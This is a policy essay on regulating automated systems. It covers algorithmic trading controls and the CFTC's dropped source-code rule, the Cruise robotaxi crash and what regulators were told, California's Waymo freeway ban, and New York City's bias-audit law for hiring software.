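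Automatic limits are not sufficient either, because they catch only what their designers thought to measure. A faulty program might send orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices and stay below every threshold for hours. Tighter limits catch more faults but also block more legitimate trades, just as a more suspicious reviewer overturns more correct decisions. After a limit stops the system, someone still has to find the cause, deal with the unwanted shares and decide when it is safe to restart.

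RTS 6 sensibly combines automatic and human control in its rule on repeated trades. The software stops itself because stopping is urgent, but only a designated employee can restart it, since that decision can wait. Firms may also let through an order that a limit has blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. This human override of a safeguard needs the extra check because a trader with an impatient client has a motive to dismiss the warning.

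### What supervisors have found recently

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate limits that applied to orders before they left the firm. Many applied these limits on an internal server that blocked any order that broke them, which is the control Knight most needed.

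Most of the weaknesses were in staff knowledge and documentation. At some firms nobody was clearly responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff barely understood how they worked. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the seller had developed the product. A few self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6.

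The FCA started from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings. It did not report testing any algorithm itself, so the finding on limits is encouraging but does not prove that the limits would hold in a crisis. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA required attestations from two firms, formally confirming that they were making the necessary changes.

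EU supervisors reached a similar but less favourable conclusion when they checked firms' pre-trade limits in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had such limits, but practice was "often divergent and not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA published the briefing in February to help national regulators supervise more consistently, but it does not bind them.

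According to ESMA, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A stop control that depends on reaching the supplier could be useless during a fast failure. Firms that have a trader approve orders before they go out might argue that this takes them outside the rules. ESMA rejects that argument because software has still determined something about the order, such as its price or timing. Trading firms therefore have no reason to exaggerate the human's role, whereas a firm might do so under Article 22 of the GDPR.

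### The proposal to open the code

A regulator cannot learn from limits and alerts why an algorithm behaved as it did. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), a set of controls for firms that trade futures by algorithm.

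The most disputed part of the CFTC's proposal concerned source code. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) explains that each firm would have had to keep all its source code in a repository and show it on request to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department. At the time, the government needed a subpoena to see it. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo said he knew of no other industry where the government had such easy access to a company's intellectual property and future strategies, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015).

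The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which set out a revised proposal, includes responses to the earlier one. Better Markets, a group that supports stricter financial regulation, called the source code provisions the most important part of the rule. It argued that without them, regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". Some industry groups accepted that firms should preserve their code and objected mainly to how the CFTC would get it.

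Trading firms mainly feared that their source code would be stolen. Someone who stole a trading algorithm could immediately copy the strategy or trade against it. Many firms doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Others argued that access without a subpoena would violate the Constitution.

Some objections were more practical. Firms that used third-party software often could not see its code, let alone hand it over. Several commenters thought CFTC staff would not understand what they received, or that code without further context could not explain a trading problem. Participants at a public meeting suggested regulators would also need log files, which record what the system did and could help identify what had triggered its actions.

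Knight's failure supports that last point. An inspector who read only the new code might have found nothing wrong. The failure came from the old code on one server, the reused flag and the missed installation. To find these causes, an inspector would have needed the neglected emails and records of what was running on each machine. The inspector could then have used the source code to see why Power Peg did not stop.

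### The 2016 compromise

In November 2016 the CFTC narrowed its proposal. Firms would have to keep their source code, the history of changes to it, and log files for five years. The CFTC could obtain these records only by subpoena or through a "special call", a demand requiring the commissioners' own approval. It could examine the code at the firm's offices or on computers without a network connection. The CFTC also limited the rules to larger traders, about 120 firms by its estimate, and let users of third-party software rely on a certificate from the supplier if they checked its accuracy.

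The record-keeping requirement had a gap because firms had to keep change histories and logs only if they produced them in the ordinary course of business. A firm that logged very little would therefore have had few records to show.

The commissioners voted two to one to release the revised proposal for public comment, the industry association FIA (2016) reported. Giancarlo (2016) explained his vote against it in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*. A company that receives a subpoena can challenge its scope, its timing or how it must hand over the material. The special call gave the company no such chance, no matter how many commissioners had to approve it. Nothing would prevent the staff who obtained code this way from passing it to the enforcement division, which would otherwise need a subpoena.

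Giancarlo also had evidence to support the fear of leaks. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency, and a former employee of a banking regulator had recently copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and then could not find the drives. The CFTC mentioned offline computers and visits to firms' offices as possibilities but wrote neither into the rule.

The CFTC defended the special call by arguing that subpoenas are typically used in enforcement investigations, while its market supervisors may need to understand a disruption when nobody suspects an offence. That difference is real but does not explain why the firm should have no say. Giancarlo pointed out that both routes needed a vote of the commissioners, so the special call would not have been faster. A rule that let firms object within a few days and required the CFTC to read the code at the firms'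 premises would have met most of these concerns and still allowed inspection without an accusation.

### Withdrawal and replacement

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 by a vote of three to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ruled out making firms disclose source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier proposal a "likely unconstitutional" overreach, though no court ruled on it. The withdrawal also ended the proposed duty to preserve code, which parts of the industry had supported. This may have been the greater loss, because a subpoena cannot recover a version that the firm has already deleted.

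Quintenz also argued that exchanges and trading firms already had good reason to control these risks themselves. Knight's case complicates that view, because the firm bore the huge loss from its own error, yet the prospect of such a loss had not led it to check one server. Self-interest is probably a stronger safeguard in trading than in lending, but firms can still underestimate a failure they have never experienced.

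In December 2020 the CFTC replaced the proposal with three broad principles. The vote was four to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). The principles apply to exchanges and not directly to trading firms. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions (CFTC, 2020).

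Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, argued that detailed rules would become outdated and that exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did. Rostin Behnam, who voted against the principles, thought they required almost nothing new. The CFTC had written that exchanges were already addressing most, if not all, of the risks. Behnam gave the example of a futures market where message traffic rose tenfold in autumn 2019. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and cutting off repeat offenders, but Behnam thought a rule requiring message limits could have prevented the episode.

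Exchanges are well placed to block a flood of orders, whoever sends it, but each exchange sees only the orders that reach it. Knight's orders were spread over several venues, so each venue might have seen heavy but tolerable traffic while the firm's total exposure grew out of control. Limits at the exchange therefore cannot fully replace limits inside the firm.

### Asking for a description instead

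EU regulators can learn a good deal about an algorithm without reading its code. Under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, they can require a firm to describe its trading strategies, regularly or on request. They can also demand details of the system's limits, its main risk controls and how the firm tested it. The article lets them request further information at any time, and does not mention source code.

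This is a reasonable first step, because a regulator can read a description faster than code and a description is less useful to a thief. An accurate answer about limits would also have exposed Knight's main weakness, which was that its $2 million limit could not block an order.

Knight might not have given an accurate answer. Its written account of its controls left out one major trading group at first, and did not include another trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the rule took effect. Knight did not fully understand its own systems, though there is no sign that it meant to deceive anyone. A regulator that relied on its description would have made the same mistake. Descriptions work best if the regulator can check a few of them against logs, test orders or, in a serious case, the code.

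### Source code in trade treaties

Giancarlo also objected that foreign governments would copy Regulation AT. The US government had opposed China's attempts to obtain the source code of US technology firms, and a similar domestic rule would have undermined that position. Governments were also writing limits on demands for source code into trade treaties, and those limits might prevent legitimate inspection.

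Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, bars a member from demanding source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software that belongs to someone from another member country. The article covers only mass-market software, but not software for critical infrastructure. It has no express exception for investigations, so a government that wanted source code for one would have to rely on the article's limited scope or on the treaty's general exceptions.

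Article 19.16 of the USMCA, between the US, Mexico and Canada, protects source code more broadly, since it is not limited to mass-market software and also covers algorithms expressed in the code. But it lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve code and provide it for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

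Suppose a US company sells hiring software in Canada, and applicants complain that it discriminates. On the narrower reading of Article 19.16, the Canadian regulator can demand the source code to investigate the complaint. It can also demand the code when nobody has alleged an offence, because the words "inspection" and "examination" cover such checks. On this reading, the clause only stops governments from making foreign companies hand over their code to enter the market, which is what its supporters say they fear.

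The broader reading emphasizes the word "specific". If Canada required every seller of hiring software to submit its code before the first sale, the requirement would be a condition for sale, and there would be no specific case to investigate yet. A law that sent the code to a private auditor could also fall outside the exception, which mentions only regulators and courts. On this reading, the treaty permits inspection after harm but obstructs the routine checks that might prevent it.

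The text of Article 19.16 supports the narrower reading when a regulator examines a particular product, and the broader reading when a law imposes a general duty to hand over code in advance. A clause like this would probably have permitted the 2016 version of Regulation AT, which required firms to preserve code and produce it when the commissioners approved a particular request. A law that requires companies to let officials run test cases should not conflict with Article 19.16, because it does not require access to the code.

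The US government later shared some of the doubts. In October 2023 it withdrew support for source code and data provisions in World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations on electronic commerce, saying Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The text WTO negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no source code clause.

Smaller trade agreements have continued to restrict government demands for source code. The digital trade agreement that the EU and Singapore signed in May 2025 does so, but still allows regulators to obtain code in some circumstances. In an agreement with the US that October, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to provide access to source code as a condition of doing business there. The EU's AI Act lets authorities request source code in some cases, so the EU evidently believes that its treaties allow inspection.

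## Driverless cars: what companies must show and who can stop them

When a driverless taxi crashes, investigators have no driver to question, so they depend heavily on the operator's cameras, logs and staff. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, learned of the dragging from another government agency.

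Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports, and most of the details below come from them.

### Twenty feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit them at about 18.6 mph, ran over them and stopped. Exponent thought a human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision either.

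The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The software had wrongly registered a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. The car drove on for about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

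Cruise had remote staff connected to the car, but the software made the decision to move. Less than nine seconds passed between the impact and the final stop, and nobody could have intervened in a tenth of a second. A safeguard that fast had to be automatic, as in automated trading.

People had time to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving. The next day, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. The cars stayed on the road for three more weeks. The DMV could have overruled Vogt and West immediately, but it did not yet know that the car had moved again.

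### What each regulator saw

More than 100 Cruise employees learned of the dragging before the company briefed any regulator. It was the "Biggest issue candidly", according to notes from a preparatory meeting. But staff planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Agency | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it could clearly see the dragging |
| --- | --- | --- |
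| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | Staff did not mention the dragging, and the video kept cutting out | That afternoon, when Cruise sent the file |
| California DMV | Staff did not mention the dragging, and the two sides disagree about how much of the video they played | 13 October, when Cruise uploaded the file |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | An employee described the crash by phone without the dragging | 19 October, when Cruise sent the file |
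| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Staff played the whole video without technical trouble | During the briefing |

Only the city officials asked about the dragging that day. One asked, "this car moves with the woman underneath it ..." and Cruise's staff confirmed it. The other agencies did not know to ask. One interviewee told Quinn Emanuel that an employee had said after the DMV meeting, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask."

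Officials could also ask the right question and get a wrong answer. According to Cruise's notes, a NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, and a Cruise engineer said yes. Exponent later found that the software had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but had not identified or tracked them as a person after the impact. The official had no way to check the answer during the meeting.

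Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. Its ten-day follow-up listed no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its 30-day report, after GM pressed it to do so. It filed no narrative report with the DMV because it understood that requirement to cover only cars on a testing permit, and this car had a permit for commercial service.

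When the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, Cruise first showed it a six-camera version without the front views that captured the impact most clearly, and officials insisted on the original. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which video the DMV had seen on 3 October.

A regulator that depends on a briefing sees what the company selects, and may later be unable to prove what it saw. For serious crashes, the fairly simple remedy is to require the company to hand over the original video and logs within a day, whether or not anyone asks. NHTSA says it discovered the omissions in Cruise's reports by watching video it had requested. The regulator can keep the files confidential, as with a lender's source code.

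### Suspension, penalties and closure

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October with immediate effect. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave as grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision.

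Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but no regulators. But in November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. A company may admit a charge partly to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what each employee intended, but it is a good reason not to treat a company's own investigation as conclusive, even a detailed and critical one.

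Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. It also paid the CPUC $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC ruling had required it to justify paying less than the maximum.

Together these penalties came to about $2.1 million. The suspension probably hurt Cruise far more, since it stopped the company's driverless service in its home city and ended its plans to expand there. In December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources required, so the crash may not have been the main reason the business ended.

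### What companies must report now

The federal rule that Cruise broke is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It covers crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2023 companies had one day to report a crash like Cruise's and had to update the report after ten days. Since the order's third amendment, in June 2025, they have had five days to report serious crashes, including any that injure a pedestrian, and they report less serious ones monthly. In a notice on OMB.report, a site that collects federal paperwork filings, NHTSA says the amendment reduced the reporting burden and focused reporting more on safety-critical information.

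Five days is a reasonable limit for an accurate written account, and more time would not have fixed Cruise's reports. Its engineers understood the dragging within hours, but the company still omitted it from its report on day ten. The order also relies on companies to classify their own technology. According to NHTSA, some companies' earlier reports confused fully automated systems with driver assistance, which a human must supervise.

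Crash reports alone cannot give a crash rate, because that requires the number of miles driven. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its mileage, fleet size, software updates and traffic violations. The same information would be useful to have about every operator before something goes wrong.

California's DMV adopted rules in 2026 that extend incident reporting to cars in commercial service, closing the gap that Cruise had relied on. Companies must also report events that may not involve a crash, such as hard braking, failures of the driving system and cars that get stuck on the road. A car that blocks a fire engine can lead to someone's death without ever appearing in federal crash data.

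The California rules also set standards for remote staff. They distinguish remote drivers, who control a car from elsewhere, from remote assistants, who give the software information or guidance while it continues to drive. The distinction matters after a crash because "a human was connected" could mean that someone could have braked or only that someone could have advised the software.

### How police and firefighters can intervene

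People outside the company sometimes need to control a driverless car too. A California law, Assembly Bill 1777, gave emergency services several ways to do so from July 2026.

An officer or firefighter can call a dedicated emergency line, or speak to a remote operator through a device in the car. The DMV's rules require an answer within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to see the car's situation and have authority to keep it still or move it as the responders direct. After the Cruise crash, responders repeatedly told the remote operator to keep the car parked while they freed the pedestrian. In other emergencies they may need the car moved, for instance if it has stopped in front of a fire station. The rules also call for access to a manual override, so responders can move the car themselves.

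Remote staff who can quickly help one car may not keep up when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. Waymo said that its cars had sent remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation, which caused delays.

Emergency services can also order a whole fleet out of an area by sending what the law calls an emergency geofencing message. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The message acts as a stop control for that area, even if the software cannot recognise the emergency. But at 25 mph a car travels about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it must still respond to flares, cones and hand signals. The company also has to verify who sent the message, because a false one could remove its taxis from a neighbourhood.

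In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under the new law, an officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV.

The notice carries no automatic fine, but an ordinary traffic fine would barely affect a company of Waymo's size. The notice is more useful as evidence, since one illegal turn may reveal a fault in every car with the same software. Its value depends on whether officers write notices and whether the DMV acts on patterns in them.

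### California takes Waymo off the freeways

The DMV acted on such a pattern in November 2026. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

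On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits. It will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets.

In its 2023 statement on Cruise, the California DMV said it could suspend or revoke permits immediately if there was an unreasonable risk to the public. The power to restrict part of a service is more useful in a case like Waymo's. An authority that can only close a whole service may hesitate until someone gets hurt, because a mistaken closure is so disruptive. A freeway restriction is less disruptive, so the DMV can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence.

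Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents, that its cars did not collide with anything, and that it was working with officials to resume freeway service. It also voluntarily paused freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway trips: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

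The wider pause makes sense, since a fault in how the software handles roadworks would probably affect cars in other states too. But California could not have ordered that pause, so passengers in Phoenix depended on Waymo's own judgement or on federal action.

### What a good average record settles

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safe overall. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

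If that estimate is right, for every 18 injury crashes Waymo's cars had, human drivers would have had 100 over the same distance. Closing the whole service would then probably cause injuries, because many passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. Even the freeway ban adds risk if it sends trips onto city streets with more junctions and pedestrians. The record is therefore a good argument against suspending the whole service over a few incidents.

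If a robotaxi fleet drives mostly in cities, its overall crash rate is much weaker evidence of its safety on freeways than in cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 95 million miles in cities and 5 million on freeways, and that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on both. Humans would have 100 crashes over the same miles. If the robotaxis have 9.5 in cities and 8.5 on freeways, they have 82% fewer crashes than humans overall but 70% more on freeways.

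Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is that bad. But an average can hide a dangerous setting, particularly one that makes up a small share of the miles. Injury figures also leave out near misses, such as a car driving into a work zone when no worker is in its path. A software update can change every car in the fleet at once, so a record that ends in June may describe versions no longer in use by November.

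Cruise's leaders mistakenly used an average to answer a question about a specific fault. The October crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving, and Vogt called it an "edge case". That record was relevant to how often such a crash might happen, but every car with the same software might still drive off with a person underneath.

More useful figures for deciding when Waymo can return to the freeways would be the number of construction closures its cars have encountered and the number they have entered. Waymo should be able to work these out from its logs, and the DMV should ask for both the figures and the logs.

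## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City also relies on averages. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to publish statistics on how their hiring software treats men, women and different racial groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) says New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Outside auditors hired by the employers carry out these audits, not city officials.

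### Which tools and which duties

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, but only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Jones Day's *New York City Releases Final Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) dates the final rules to April 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that these rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The law does not apply if recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors.

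An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and post a summary of the latest results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, this notice must also explain how to request an alternative process. The employer can refuse that request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree.

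Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. If it means one tool, fines for that tool total at most $547,500 a year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it. The law places all these duties on employers, although most rent their software. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere.

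### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a hiring tool advances 60 of 200 applicants from one group (30%) and 45 of 250 from another (18%), the second group's impact ratio is 18 / 30, or 0.6, meaning that its members advance 60% as often as members of the first. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the tool would have to advance 15 more applicants from the second group.

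Employers care about 0.8 because of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb US federal agencies use to decide when a gap in selection rates suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing it, but may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

The ratio measures who gets through, so a tool could score well on it and still be useless. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, given enough applicants. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) says that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Local Law 144 does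 not require an audit to test this kind of validity.

The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 the EEOC reached its first settlement over bias in hiring software, in a case about a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that system would not have reported results by age, and it would not have to report them by disability either. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), writing from inside an auditing firm, describe the law's tests as a minimum in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The audit also misses individual errors. If the software misreads the dates on one CV and rejects a qualified person, the impact ratio barely changes.

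Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can be badly misleading if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews the top 50, and they are 40 men and 10 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

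### Employers that leave no trace

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

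The study cannot show how many of the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

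Those 23 may have been right, but that depends on how much weight recruiters give the score, which nobody outside the company can see. Two employers can use identical software, and only one may have to publish an audit. The other does not have to disclose that it uses the software or explain why it thinks the law does not apply. German courts had a similar problem in deciding how strongly banks rely on credit scores, but there the refused borrower at least knew that a score existed. Colorado and California have since written rules on how an employer can prove that a person really made the decision.

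Some employers avoided the law by giving up the software. One told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This reduces bias from software, but it may not reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can also be biased and do not have to publish impact ratios.

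A later, more thorough search had similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had one. The search found a 2024 successor for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could still compare them.

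### What the State Comptroller found

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits.

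The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. The department had not followed its own procedures for these checks, nor had it consulted the city's technology office, although it could have.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so even a perfect check of them would have missed employers that published nothing. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, since most of the test complaints never reached the department and it was not looking for violations in other ways.

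The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined, citing limited resources, to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement. The department's explanation suggests that money was a bigger obstacle than its legal powers.

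WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has increased the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's budget and staff and given it a research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. For Local Law 144, the department could best use its new capacity by questioning employers that have published nothing, which goes beyond what it promised the Comptroller.

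### Who controls the audit

Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not necessarily improve them. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, yet the employer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that auditors' independence matters. In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013), which Wright and colleagues cite, auditors chosen and paid by the Indian factories they inspected tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of who pays,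 but a city could adopt all of them.

Employers also influence which results the public sees. Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements, and they suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. In interviews for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding bad results can be rational, because a published bad ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and such a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines.

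Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. This is closer to the earlier study's finding, that 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8, than it looks, because an audit can contain 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, roughly 40% of such audits would include at least one that did. Neither study includes audits that employers did not make public.

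The employer or its software supplier also provides the data. The rules let an auditor pool applicants from several employers that use the same tool. In the table below, the first row repeats the figures from the worked example, and the second adds invented figures for other employers.

| Applicants | First group advanced | Second group advanced | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This employer's | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 250 (18%) | 0.6 |
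| Other employers' | 240 of 800 (30%) | 225 of 750 (30%) | 1.0 |
| All together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 0.9 |

The employer can publish 0.9, and readers cannot find the 0.6 behind it. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit. Combining data from different jobs can hide gaps in the same way. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

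If there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, and about 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the made-up applicants' scores, so the results probably had nothing to do with how the tool treats real people. Auditors can also leave out some past data, such as data from particular periods, as long as they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

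Missing information is a more common problem, and often nobody's fault, because applicants may decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose that 50 more people applied in the worked example without stating their group. If all 50 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them, that group's rate would be 45 / 300, or 15%, and the ratio would be 0.5. If the tool instead advanced all 50, the second group's rate would be 95 / 300, or about 31.7%, which is higher than the first group's, and the ratio would be about 1.06.

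Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how often the tool selected people who had not stated their group, but the law does not require this.

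### What deeper access would add

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than running test inputs and observing the outputs. Many Local Law 144 auditors may not be able to do even that. They can calculate an impact ratio from past applications with only a table of who applied and who advanced. The law does not specify what access auditors must have, and they rarely report what access they had.

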